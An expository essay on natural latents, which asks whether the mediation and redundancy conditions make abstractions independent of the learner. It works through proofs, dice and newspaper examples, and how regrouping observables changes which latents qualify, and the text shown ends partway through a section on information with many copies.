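# Do the redundancy and mediation conditions for natural latents make abstractions independent of the learner?

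## What natural latents are and what independence from the learner would mean

A natural latent is a variable that summarises what several pieces of data have in common and leaves out whatever belongs to only one of them. Wentworth and Lorell define it in *Natural Latents* (2025) by two conditions from information theory, mediation and redundancy. Their usual example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Every sizeable region of the gas has the same temperature, and someone who knows that temperature learns nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in another.

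The definition serves a larger conjecture, the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth's *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that most human concepts are summaries of this sort, and that minds built very differently arrive at roughly the same ones. On this view, temperature is something a learner finds. If the hypothesis is wrong, temperature may be an artefact of how humans happen to sort their experience, and another learner might do just as well without it. The two conditions make part of this dispute precise enough for proof, though it is harder to say how large a part.

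### Same predictions, different variables

The underdetermination of theory by evidence is an old reason to doubt that good learners must share concepts. The observations that test a scientific theory do not imply it, so several theories may imply the same observations. W. V. O. Quine did the most to make this idea famous, and in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975) he tried to determine when two such theories are genuine rivals.

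The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes Quine's trivial case, which is swapping the words "molecule" and "electron" throughout physics. The new theory predicts exactly what the old one did, because neither word occurs in any report of an observation. The two theories contradict each other on paper, but translating those two words reconciles them. The interesting case would be a pair of theories that make the same predictions but that no such translation could reconcile, or in Quine's phrase, "not reconcilable by reconstrual of predicates". He thought it an open question whether such pairs exist.

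A less trivial example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* takes from Bas van Fraassen, compares Newton's mechanics with the whole universe at rest to the same mechanics with the whole universe moving at a constant velocity. No measurement could tell the two apart. Kyle Stanford replies that the velocity was never a proper part of the theory and that physicists should remove it. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin object that new instruments change what people can observe, so two theories that agree on every observation today may disagree later. Their objection also applies to any theory that starts from agreement in prediction, because that agreement always concerns a particular set of observations.

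The same problem arises for learners who use probabilities. Suppose a box holds two loaded dice. One lands on six with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Somebody draws a die at random and rolls it twice, and Alice and Bob hear only whether each roll was a six. Alice's model has a hidden variable for which die was drawn, and this variable sets the chance of a six on both rolls. Bob doesn't know about the box. In his model, the first roll is a six with probability 0.5, and a hidden switch determines whether the second roll copies it. The second roll copies the first with probability 0.64, and otherwise it is a six with probability 0.5, regardless of the first. Both models give 0.41 for two sixes, 0.41 for none, and 0.09 for each of the mixed results. Alice and Bob would therefore accept all the same bets on the two rolls, but their hidden variables don't correspond in any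 obvious way.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (johnswentworth, 2024) describes the same problem in general terms, with two agents who agree on the odds of anything they can observe directly but whose world models may have quite different internal structures. In the theory's terms, the two rolls are the *observables*, the die and the switch are *latents* (unobserved variables that a model uses to explain or summarise the observables), and the shared table of probabilities is the *predictive distribution*.

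Yet people do understand one another. Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children learn a new word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had already identified most of the candidate meanings before hearing it. So concepts clearly do converge to some extent, at least among humans. Wentworth and Lorell want a property that an agent can check in its own concept and that guarantees the concept can be translated into another agent's model.

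### Entropy and mutual information

The guarantee rests on four quantities, and the box of dice supplies a value for each.

The *entropy* of a variable X measures how uncertain X is, in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A variable with two equally likely values has an entropy of 1 bit. If the odds are nine to one, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and if one value is certain, it is 0. Alice begins with 1 bit of uncertainty about which die it is.

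*Conditional entropy*, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. Whatever the result of the first roll, Alice is 90 per cent sure which die it is once she hears it, so 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X). Before seeing the first roll, Alice has 1 bit of uncertainty about the second. After seeing it, she expects the second to match with probability 0.82, which leaves 0.68 bits of uncertainty, so the two rolls share 0.32 bits.

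*Conditional independence* means that two variables share no information once a third is known, or I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0. If Alice knows which die is on the table, she learns nothing about the second roll from the first, and the mutual information between the rolls falls from 0.32 bits to zero.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ satisfies *mediation* over observables X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ:

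P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent Λ a *mediator* if the observables are independent given Λ. The standard example is the bias of a die. When the bias is unknown, a run of sixes suggests more sixes to come, but only because it is evidence about the bias. When the condition holds only approximately, its error is the information that the observables still share given Λ, I(X₁;X₂|Λ). Alice's die is a perfect mediator, but Bob's switch is a bad one. When the switch is set to copy, the two rolls share one bit, so on average they share 0.64 bits given the switch, twice what they share without conditioning on it.

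*Redundancy* is the condition that each observable, alone, fixes the latent. There must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

and the error is the entropy that remains, H(Λ|Xᵢ), for whichever observable does worst. The example in *Natural Latents* is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, where the observables are small patches of the picture that show the bicycle. If the bicycle is equally likely to be red, blue, green or black, its colour carries 2 bits, and one look at any patch removes both. A latent of this kind is a *redund*.

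Neither condition implies the other. The die is a perfect mediator over two rolls, but it is a poor redund because a single roll leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Colour is a good redund over the patches but may fail as a mediator. Suppose the photographer was equally likely to work in sunshine or at dusk, and every patch shows which. Two patches then still share one bit of information given the colour, because both show the light. Adding the light to the latent fixes this. Colour and light can both be read from every patch, and together they make the patches independent if nothing else connects them (if, say, the scratches on the frame are unrelated to the mud on the mudguard).

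A *natural latent* is a latent that is both a mediator and a redund over the same observables. Mediation requires the latent to contain enough information, while redundancy limits what it can contain. A complete record of the observables is always a mediator, because it leaves nothing about them uncertain, but it usually contains far too much for one observable to determine. A constant is always a redund, because any observable determines its value, but it is a mediator only if the observables are already independent. A natural latent therefore has to contain everything the observables share and nothing that any of them lacks. Two latents that carry the same information count as the same latent, as temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit do.

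In Newton's drifting universe, no observation can reduce a physicist's uncertainty about the drift velocity. The velocity's entropy conditional on any observable equals its full entropy, so it fails the redundancy condition as badly as a variable can. The definition of a natural latent therefore formally excludes the velocity, which Stanford recommended excluding on philosophical grounds.

The conditions usually hold only approximately, so a latent counts as natural if both errors stay below some *tolerance* ε. Whether it does can depend on how someone groups the data into observables. If X₁ and X₂ are each a batch of five rolls instead of a single roll, the die still mediates perfectly, and the uncertainty that one batch leaves about the die falls from 0.47 bits to about 0.04. This grouping makes the die approximately a natural latent. For a die whose bias could be anything, Wentworth and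 Lorell suggest two batches of 500.

### Five ways in which learners differ

Wentworth and Lorell prove that when two agents make the same predictions, an agent with a natural latent can recover it from the other agent's latent if that latent is a mediator. Learners differ in more than one respect, so this result alone doesn't show that natural latents are independent of the learner. In this report, a latent is *learner-relative* if it varies with the learner while the world stays the same. At least five features of a learner might cause this variation.

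1. Learners may use different internal variables to generate the same predictions, as Alice and Bob do. To say that a latent is independent of the learner in this sense is to say that it can be read off from the other party's variables, whatever they are.
2. Their sensors and data may differ. A camera that records only shades of grey takes patches of the same bicycle, and from those patches nobody can recover whether it is red or green. The claim of independence would now be that learners with different inputs still arrive at the same latents.
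3. One learner may know more at the outset. Imagine a witness who saw which die came out of the box. For her the two rolls are already independent, so a constant satisfies both conditions, and which die it is has ceased to be an uncertain variable at all. Alice, at the same table, still needs it.
4. They may want different things. A courier wonders whether the bicycle will fit in his van and a thief wonders what it would fetch. Neither condition contains a term for goals, which might seem to settle the matter, except that goals can influence what a learner bothers to observe.
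5. Their computing power may be unequal. Suppose each patch displayed, in place of paint, the product of two enormous primes, the smaller of which encoded the colour. The factorisation is unique, so the conditional entropy of the colour is zero and redundancy holds exactly. No existing computer could extract the colour.

Learner-independence is a separate claim in each case, and proving it in one case does not prove it in the others. Wentworth and Lorell built their theory for differences in internal variables. They consider two Bayesian agents (who hold probabilities and revise them by the rules of probability) who already share a predictive distribution over the relevant observables. They also assume that the agents "can agree (or converge) on *some* way to break up" what they observe into separate observables, a division called the *split* here. Under those assumptions, Alice and Bob can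 explain the rolls in entirely different ways, but they must agree on how likely two sixes are and on what counts as a roll.

The natural abstraction hypothesis goes further than this, since minds built differently will often have different senses and histories. Its sympathisers accept that it has limits. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay on Wentworth and Lorell's work, says that all latents are specific to an environment, so aliens need not arrive with our concepts and could be expected to converge on some of them only after observing Earth with senses that pick up some of the same data. The essay adds that language models have mostly observed text written by people, which is a different environment from the physical one. Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, told Wentworth he suspected that natural abstractions depend on the observer's goals, and gave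 pressure as an example.

### Two readings of the result

On one reading, the conditions make natural latents independent of the learner. Once the predictive distribution and the split are given, whether a variable is natural is determined by calculation. Bob's preferences cannot make his switch a natural latent, and any agent who does the calculation correctly will get 0.64 bits. The inputs are not a matter of preference either, since bad probabilities have bad consequences. Someone who thinks two sixes are as likely as one six will lose money betting against Alice and Bob until he changes his mind. If competent learners must make the same predictions about the same things, and the same predictions yield the same natural latents, then the learner contributes little.

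On the other reading, the learner still influences the result, through the inputs to the definition. Mediation and redundancy are properties of a probability distribution, and in Wentworth and Lorell's setting that distribution belongs to an agent's model. Someone also has to choose the observables, decide how to split them, set the tolerance and say how much computation is allowed. In the box-of-dice example, changing the tolerance alone changes which latents qualify. Over two single rolls, the hidden fact about the die has a mediation error of 0 bits and a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, while a constant has errors of 0.32 and 0 bits. With a tolerance of 0.5 bits, both are natural latents, although the constant carries no information. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, neither is, though the hidden fact qualifies again if each observable is a batch of five rolls.

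Someone who holds the first reading can accept all of these figures, because a result can be objective relative to its inputs, as the area of a field is objective once its boundary is fixed. The disagreement is over what determines the definition's inputs, which are the observables and probabilities. Dependence on them weakens the hypothesis only a little if physical structure, or the requirements any successful predictor has to meet, pushes different learners towards much the same inputs. But if learners can choose them in many ways and do equally well, different learners will get different concepts from the same theorem, each natural relative to that learner's inputs.

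## What the theorem proves and what it assumes

Both readings start from the same theorem about two latents over the same observables, X₁ and X₂. If one is a mediator and the other is a redund, anyone who knows the mediator can work out the redund. Wentworth and Lorell call this "Mediator Determines Redund" and use it to derive their results about translation between agents.

### A mediator determines a redund

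In an earlier exposition, Wentworth and Lorell compare the mediator to a pipe between the two observables, X₁ and X₂. Any information that X₁ and X₂ share must go through the pipe. Since the redund can be determined from either observable alone, they share it, and so it can also be determined from the mediator.

To put this in bits, let Λ be the mediator and Λ′ the redund. Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂)

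The left side is the uncertainty that remains about the redund Λ′ given the mediator Λ. The right side is the sum of the mediation error of Λ and the two redundancy errors of Λ′, one for each observable. If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, the left side is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. If all the errors are zero, Λ′ is a function of Λ.

The inequality is much older than natural latents. Makarychev and Makarychev, in *Conditionally independent random variables*, call the version without Λ "well-known" and get the conditional version by conditioning every term on the same variable. The proof has four steps.

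1. H(Λ′|Λ) = H(Λ′|X₁,Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|Λ). For someone who knows Λ, the uncertainty about Λ′ has two parts: what would remain after seeing X₁, and what seeing X₁ would remove. This is the definition of mutual information, with Λ as a condition throughout.
2. H(Λ′|X₁,Λ) ≤ H(Λ′|X₁). Extra knowledge never increases average uncertainty, so the first part is no larger than the redundancy error for X₁.
3. I(Λ′;X₁|Λ) ≤ I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(Λ′;X₁|X₂,Λ). X₁ shares at least as much with the pair (Λ′, X₂) as with Λ′ alone. The right side is what it shares with the pair, counted one variable at a time: first X₂, then whatever Λ′ adds. The term for X₂ is the mediation error.
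4. I(Λ′;X₁|X₂,Λ) ≤ H(Λ′|X₂,Λ) ≤ H(Λ′|X₂). Nothing can remove more uncertainty about Λ′ than there is, so the last term is at most the redundancy error for X₂.

Adding these up gives the inequality. Wentworth and Lorell reach the same bound with diagrams. They draw an arrow from the mediator to each observable and attach a copy of the redund to each observable. Each copy adds at most ε_red bits of error. Deleting the observables leaves two copies of the redund that are independent given the mediator, which is possible only if the mediator determines the redund.

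No term on the right side contains both latents, so the bound holds however Λ and Λ′ are related, even if they come from the models of two agents who have never interacted. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* gives an earlier version of the argument, which assumes that the agents' latents are connected only through the data. Strict redundancy makes that assumption unnecessary.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are the observables, the bias is a perfect mediator, and the majority side in the first batch is an approximate redund. The first batch determines the majority side exactly. The second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins that are almost fair. Wentworth and Lorell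 count the larger redundancy error twice and conclude that the bias leaves at most 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority side. Keeping the two errors separate halves the bound to 0.058 bits, and a direct calculation gives about 0.04, so the bound isn't very loose here. In general, the best guess at a variable is wrong with a probability of at most half its conditional entropy in bits, so someone who knows the bias can guess the majority side and be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time.

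### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it twice.

Because a natural latent is a redund, every other mediator determines it. It is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that any other contains all its information and perhaps more. For example, a complete description of every molecule in one region of a gas is a mediator between that region and another, and it is enough to calculate the temperature.

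Because a natural latent is a mediator, it determines every other redund and is therefore the largest redund. For example, an observer can learn from either region whether the gas is above 50 °C, and this also follows from the temperature.

If two latents over the same observables are both natural, each determines the other. They carry the same information under different labels, or nearly the same if the conditions hold only approximately. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) describes a natural latent as a "Schelling point" for communication because of this uniqueness, meaning an option that people can settle on without conferring. The uniqueness depends on the strict form of redundancy. A latent that combined the coin's bias with the rainfall in Honolulu would still be a mediator, but it would fail strict redundancy because no number of flips would reveal the rainfall.

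The joint distribution of the observables also determines the entropy of an exact natural latent. If Λ is a function of each observable, then I(X₁;X₂) = H(Λ) + I(X₁;X₂|Λ). Mediation makes the last term zero, so the latent's entropy equals the mutual information between the observables.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the agreement to whole systems of latents, with a possible latent for every subset of the observables. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) derives the uniqueness of a natural latent as a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. The general theorem guarantees less about any single latent. When two agents both have perfect condensations, one agent's latent for a given subset is a function of the other's latents for that subset and all larger subsets containing it, so the two agents' latents for the same subset need not match.

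### When an exact natural latent exists

None of this guarantees that a natural latent exists. A new pair of dice makes it easy to see when one does. The low die lands on 1 with probability 0.8 and on 2 with probability 0.2. The high die lands on 3 or 4 with equal probability. Somebody picks one of the dice at random and rolls it twice. This table gives the predictive distribution.

| | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = 2 | X₂ = 3 | X₂ = 4 |
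|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X₁ = 1** | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| **X₁ = 2** | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| **X₁ = 3** | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| **X₁ = 4** | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The possible pairs form two blocks, and either roll is enough to determine which block the pair is in. Let f₁ assign "low" to a first roll of 1 or 2 and "high" to a first roll of 3 or 4, and let f₂ do the same for the second roll. Then f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), so the redundancy condition holds. The rolls are independent within each block, so the mediation condition holds too. The block label is therefore an exact natural latent. Its entropy is 1 bit, which equals the mutual information between the two rolls.

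Someone who had only the table and had never heard of the dice could still find the label. In *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014) draw a point for each value of X₁ and each value of X₂, and connect two points if that pair of values has positive probability. The points fall into connected groups, and they call the label of the group the common part of X₁ and X₂. The rows and columns of a large table may be in an order that hides the blocks. *An information theoretic necessary condition for perfect reconstruction* (2023) gives an algorithm that finds the connected groups and reorders the table to line up the blocks.

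Only the block label can be the exact natural latent. An exact redund must have f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) for every possible pair, so it has the same value at both ends of every connection and hence throughout a block. Every exact redund is therefore a function of the block label. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) calls a variable with this property the "maximal common variable". A natural latent must also determine every redund, including the label, so an exact natural latent exists if and only if the block label is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell state this condition as independence "given the value of a deterministic constraint", where the constraint is f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

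A table can fail this test in two ways, which Csirmaz (2023) separates in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*. First, a block may have a gap. Suppose the low die could never land on 2 twice running, and the missing 0.02 of probability went to a pair of 1s. Each roll would still reveal the block, but a first roll of 2 would rule out a second 2, and the label's mediation error would be about 0.02 bits. Second, a block may be full but have probabilities that don't factor into a row part and a column part, as with the original box of loaded dice. All four combinations of six and not-six are possible there, so there is only one block and its label is a constant. The two rolls are not independent, because 0.41 × 0.41 is not equal to 0.09 × 0.09, so they have no exact natural latent.

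Repeating the experiment many times, with a fresh draw from the box for each pair of rolls, wouldn't help either. Makarychev and Makarychev prove that if a table has a single block, any variable that can be recovered almost exactly from all the first rolls, and also from all the second rolls, has very little entropy. Batches of five rolls worked in the earlier example because all ten rolls came from the same die.

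Wang and colleagues apply the existence condition to a problem in cryptography. Two people want to generate a pair of correlated results without either learning more about the other's result than their own reveals. If they can only talk to each other, they can do this for exactly those tables in which the block label mediates. With the low and high dice, they openly agree on which die to use, and then each rolls a copy in private. The choice of die is the natural latent, and it accounts for all of the correlation between their results.

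Exact natural latents are rare outside such examples, because they depend on some combinations of values being impossible. Wentworth and Lorell note that if every combination has positive probability, an exact natural latent exists only when the observables are independent, and then it is a constant. The interesting cases are usually approximate, which is why the bound of ε_med + 2ε_red matters.

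### Translation between two agents

The translation result concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, with latents Λ_A and Λ_B. They assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and both latents are mediators. Alice knows nothing else about Bob's model, so a guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B must hold for every mediator he might use. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if Λ_A is natural.

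One direction is the minimality result again. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a redund. Bob's latent is a mediator, and any mediator determines any redund, so Bob's latent determines Alice's.

For the other direction, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every mediator Bob might use. Bob could use X₁ itself, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it, so the two observables are independent given X₁. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂, so her latent must be a function of each observable, which is the redundancy condition.

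Alice can't reasonably ignore the possibility that Bob uses an observable as his latent, because any model that predicts its next input from a full record of the previous one does this. In the original box of loaded dice, where Alice's latent isn't natural over single rolls, Bob could remember only the first roll. His latent would then be a perfect mediator but wouldn't determine Alice's.

Alice's latent has to be a mediator too. Otherwise a constant would qualify, since a constant is a function of any latent Bob might have. The guarantee also has to hold for every mediator Bob might use. If Bob happens to use the same variable as Alice, her latent is a function of his whether or not it is natural.

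In the approximate version, the necessary and sufficient conditions differ by a factor of two. If Alice's latent has at most ε bits of uncertainty given every perfect mediator, then its redundancy errors are at most ε. Conversely, redundancy errors of at most ε guarantee that the uncertainty is at most 2ε bits.

Alice can check both conditions without seeing Bob's model. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check that their concepts will carry over to future theories. If an old theory predicts two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory's variables explain all the dependence between those parts, then any natural latent of the old theory is a function of the new theory's variables.

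### Translation in one direction

If only Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent can be translated into hers, but the reverse translation may not exist. In the example of the box with the low and high dice, her latent is which die is on the table. The next table lists several mediators Bob could use instead.

| Bob's latent | Uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's | Uncertainty about Bob's latent, given Alice's |
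|---|---|---|
| Which block the pair is in | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The first roll | 0 bits | 0.86 bits |
| Two hidden coins | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both rolls | 0 bits | 1.72 bits |

Each of these determines the die, but the die determines only the block label, which is the only natural latent in the list. If Bob remembers both rolls, he can understand everything Alice means by "the low die", but she cannot express most of what he remembers. Translation loses nothing in either direction only if both latents are natural. Wentworth and Lorell therefore recommend that agents who want to communicate use their words for natural latents.

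A "translation" between latents need not match single variables with single variables. Suppose Bob's model contains two hidden fair coins. If they match, the model generates both rolls from the low die's probabilities, and if they differ, from the high die's. His predictions are the same as Alice's, and the two coins together are a perfect mediator, but either coin alone gives no evidence about which die it is. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, as the theorem requires, but no single variable in his model represents it, so someone searching the model one variable at a time would not find the concept of a low die.

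A reviewer of Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents: The Math* gives a less artificial example. A learner with plenty of computing power might drop the concept of a tree and keep a complete classification of kinds of tree. The concept is still a function of what the learner stores, but it may not be easy to extract. The reviewer thinks this is fine for communication but a bigger problem for anyone trying to interpret the model from outside. The theorem doesn't limit how long it takes to compute the concept from that classification.

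The theorem establishes that Bob's latent contains enough information to recover Alice's concept, but not that Bob uses that concept in his own thinking. This gap matters because the natural abstraction hypothesis is about the concepts that minds actually use. Wentworth and Lorell offer an informal reason to expect that Bob does use it. A system that has to pass its information through a narrow channel to predict one observable from another will tend towards the smallest mediator, which is the natural latent when there is one. This is plausible, but it depends on a pressure towards compression, which the theorem does not assume.

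### What the premises exclude

The translation result has four premises, and each excludes some learners or situations.

Alice and Bob must have the same predictive distribution over X₁ and X₂, because the inequality combines Bob's mediation error with Alice's redundancy errors, and all three must be calculated from the same probabilities. This excludes the case where Bob saw which die came out of the box. The agents can still disagree about anything else, including other observables. Exact agreement about X₁ and X₂ is still a strong assumption. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* names small differences in prediction as the main remaining loophole, but notes that the agents could in principle settle them by experiment.

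Alice and Bob must also divide what they observe in the same way. If Bob's latent makes the top and bottom halves of a photograph independent, he may still have nothing that does so for the left and right halves. In that case, the theorem doesn't apply to a latent that Alice defines over the left and right halves.

The third premise is that Bob's latent mediates, and some good predictors seem to violate it. In the box with the low and high dice, Bob might have no hidden variable, only a list of the odds of the second roll for each possible first roll. His latent is then in effect a constant, and conditioning on a constant leaves the rolls sharing 1 bit of information. The bound therefore allows 1 bit of uncertainty about the die, which is all the uncertainty there is. The switch in Bob's earlier model fails for the same reason.

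However, this premise excludes fewer cases than it seems to. Bob looks at the first roll whenever he predicts the second, and if the first roll counts as part of his internal state, that state is a mediator. More generally, suppose a system forms an internal state from X₁ and predicts X₂ from that state as well as anyone could from X₁ itself. Then X₁ adds no information about X₂ once the state is known, so the state is a mediator. The premise fails when someone examines only part of the state on which the predictions depend, or when the predictions are worse than they could be. Each bit of Bob's mediation error adds at most one bit to the bound, so a small shortfall weakens the result only slightly.

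Finally, the theorem requires Alice to have a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two flips of a coin of unknown bias, where no natural latent exists to a good approximation. Alice and Bob may still use the same concept there, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The theorem covers only some concepts, and it does not show how many human concepts are among them.

When all four premises hold, Bob can replace his internal variables with any others that explain the same table, and Alice's latent will still be a function of the new ones. The choice of internal variables, the first of the five ways in which learners differ, therefore doesn't affect which latent is natural. In the exact case, the natural latent is the block label, and anyone can find the blocks from the table alone.

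## Choosing and grouping the low-level variables

Anyone can find the blocks in a table of probabilities once someone has chosen the rows and columns. The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have made the same choice. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the two observables as separated in space or time, but their proofs allow any division. If different divisions lead to different natural latents, a learner can influence the result by choosing the division.

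### Recoding a single observable

Some differences in how learners describe the data have no effect. Suppose Alice stores a patch of a photograph as a list of pixels, X₁, and Bob stores the same patch as a losslessly compressed file, Y₁. Then Y₁ = g(X₁), where g is one-to-one, meaning that different patches always have different files.

Bob has the file g(x) exactly when Alice has the patch x. The two events therefore have the same probability, alone or in combination with any values of X₂ and Λ. Entropy and mutual information depend only on probabilities, not on the names of the values, so

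H(Λ|Y₁) = H(Λ|X₁) and I(Y₁;X₂|Λ) = I(X₁;X₂|Λ)

The same argument applies to X₂. Recoding one observable, or each of them separately, only renames or reorders the rows and columns of the probability table. Both errors of every candidate latent stay the same, so the same latents qualify at any given tolerance.

This covers much more than changes of units and labels. An observable may have thousands of components, and g may mix all of them together, provided it uses nothing from the other observable. For example, a physicist can switch from describing the particles in one region by their positions to describing them by their centre of mass and their displacements from it, without changing the natural latents between that region and another.

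Recoding an observable in a way that discards detail, as a blurry camera does, can raise the redundancy error for that observable but never lower it, because there is less detail from which to infer the latent. It can also reduce the mediation error, but not increase it, because the observables have less information to share.

### Recoding and regrouping across the split

A small example shows what happens when a change crosses the split. Two newspapers report the same football match, which the home side and the away side were equally likely to win. The bits s₁ and s₂ are the results they print, which always agree. Each paper also tosses its own fair coin and prints the outcome, a in the first and b in the second. Together, the four bits s₁, a, s₂ and b have 3 bits of entropy.

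Suppose a librarian files the cuttings by newspaper, so that X₁ = (s₁, a) and X₂ = (s₂, b). Either file alone determines who won the match, and once that is known, the files have nothing else in common. The match result is therefore an exact natural latent.

Now suppose she files them by subject, with X₁ = (s₁, s₂) and X₂ = (a, b). The two files are independent, so only a constant is an exact natural latent. The match result is still a mediator, but it fails the redundancy condition because the file of coin tosses leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about it.

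There are seven ways to divide four bits into two groups. The match result is a natural latent in the four that put s₁ and s₂ in different groups, and a constant is a natural latent in the other three. Dividing the data as finely as possible doesn't avoid the choice, because there is no exact natural latent when every bit is a separate observable. The match result fails because it can't be determined from a coin toss, and a constant fails because it leaves s₁ and s₂ dependent.

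The librarian can also remove the latent without moving anything between files. Instead of s₂, she could record s₁ XOR s₂, which is 0 if the two papers agree and 1 if they disagree. This loses no information, because anyone with s₁ and the new bit can recover s₂. But the new bit is always 0, so the second file no longer contains any evidence about the match. Regrouping won't bring the latent back, because the new description consists of three independent bits and a constant.

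She can even replace it with a different latent. If she records s₁ XOR s₂ XOR a, the entry always equals a, and the first paper's coin toss becomes the natural latent.

| Entry recorded in place of s₂ | First file | Second file | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₂ itself | s₁, a | s₂, b | The match result |
| s₁ XOR s₂ | s₁, a | 0, b | A constant |
| s₁ XOR s₂ XOR a | s₁, a | a, b | The first coin toss |

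Anyone can convert each of these archives into the others, and all of them support the same predictions about the newspapers. Yet the match result and the coin toss are independent, so neither can be translated into the other. The theorem allows this because it applies only to agents with the same observables.

*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's research programme by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, gives a physical example. Two particles are either both at positive positions or both at negative ones, so each particle's position shows which side they are on. Physicists can equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, but then the redundancy disappears.

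Suppose the two particles scatter independently around either +3 or −3, with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. Someone who sees one particle will misjudge the side about once in 740 tries. The positions are also independent given the side, so the side is very nearly a natural latent. If we instead describe the particles by their centre of mass and the difference between their positions, the centre of mass still shows the side, but the difference is independent of the centre of mass, so only a constant is a natural latent. This change of description matters because the two particles belong to different observables, and it would be harmless if they belonged to the same one.

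The review also mentions that adding copies of variables is an easier way to change what is redundant. If the librarian puts a photocopy of the first paper's coin toss into the second file, the natural latent grows from 1 bit to 2.

Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue" has the same structure. *Counterfactuals and Grue* defines a thing as grue if it is green and observed, or blue and unobserved. Every observed emerald is both green and grue, but people expect the unobserved ones to be green. If "blue" and "unobserved" each count as 1, an emerald is grue when the XOR of its colour and its observation bit is 0. Someone who starts with "grue" can recover the colour by applying XOR with the observation bit again, so logic alone doesn't favour either word. Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, describes a popular answer: an observed emerald would still have been green if nobody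 had observed it, but it would not have been grue. Someone who uses only mediation and redundancy can't give this answer, because both conditions depend on probabilities and not on what would have happened otherwise.

Philosophers of causation have a similar problem. According to *The problem of variable choice* (2016), many methods of causal inference give different results for the same system depending on which variables a researcher uses. *Green and grue causal variables* builds on Spirtes's result that two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well. The paper extends the result to systems of linear equations and examines how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help in choosing between the sets.

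Considering interventions would help the librarian choose between the two sets of variables. A printer can change s₂ without touching the first newspaper, but changing s₁ while keeping the note of disagreement fixed means altering both newspapers. This is a good reason to prefer the original bits, though it depends on how newspapers are made rather than on the redundancy or mediation condition.

### Why larger groups give smaller errors

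Grouping can also help a latent qualify as natural, as with the batches of die rolls. Wentworth and Lorell suggest two batches of 500 because their error bound grows with the number of observables. With 1,000 separate rolls, the die's bias is approximately natural under a looser form of redundancy, since any 999 rolls give about the same estimate of it, but the error bound is poor. The bound should be much better with two batches.

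Larger groups have this effect in general. Suppose someone merges two observables, X₁ and X₂, in a list of three or more. The merged observable contains at least as much evidence about Λ as either did separately, so the redundancy error can't rise. With several observables, the mediation error is the total dependence that remains among them given Λ:

H(X₁|Λ) + … + H(Xₙ|Λ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ|Λ)

Merging replaces H(X₁|Λ) + H(X₂|Λ) with H(X₁,X₂|Λ), which is never larger. The mediation error therefore can't rise either.

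So a latent that is natural over a fine division of the data is also natural over every coarser division into at least two groups. Since exact natural latents are unique, all those coarser divisions have the same one. This is the clearest case in which the choice of grouping doesn't matter. For example, if somebody picks the low die or the high die from the earlier box and rolls it ten times, each roll reveals which die it is, so any such grouping of the rolls gives the same latent.

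A latent may qualify only after the variables are grouped, and then it can depend on how the learner groups them. Suppose the 1,000 rolls alternate between a red die and a blue die with unrelated biases. If the learner groups them into earlier and later rolls, the natural latent is approximately the pair of biases, but if the learner groups them by colour, it is a constant. Dependence between variables in the same group doesn't count towards either condition, so a learner who puts all the red rolls together doesn't need a latent for the red die's bias.

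### Information with many copies

One reply is that the concepts people share are about information with many copies, which stays redundant under almost any regrouping. Suppose a learner assigns each variable to a side of the split by tossing a coin. A bit satisfies redundancy exactly if there is a copy of it on each side. If the bit has two copies, both end up on the same side half the time. With ten copies, the probability that all of them end up on one side is 1 in 512, and with 100 it is 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰.

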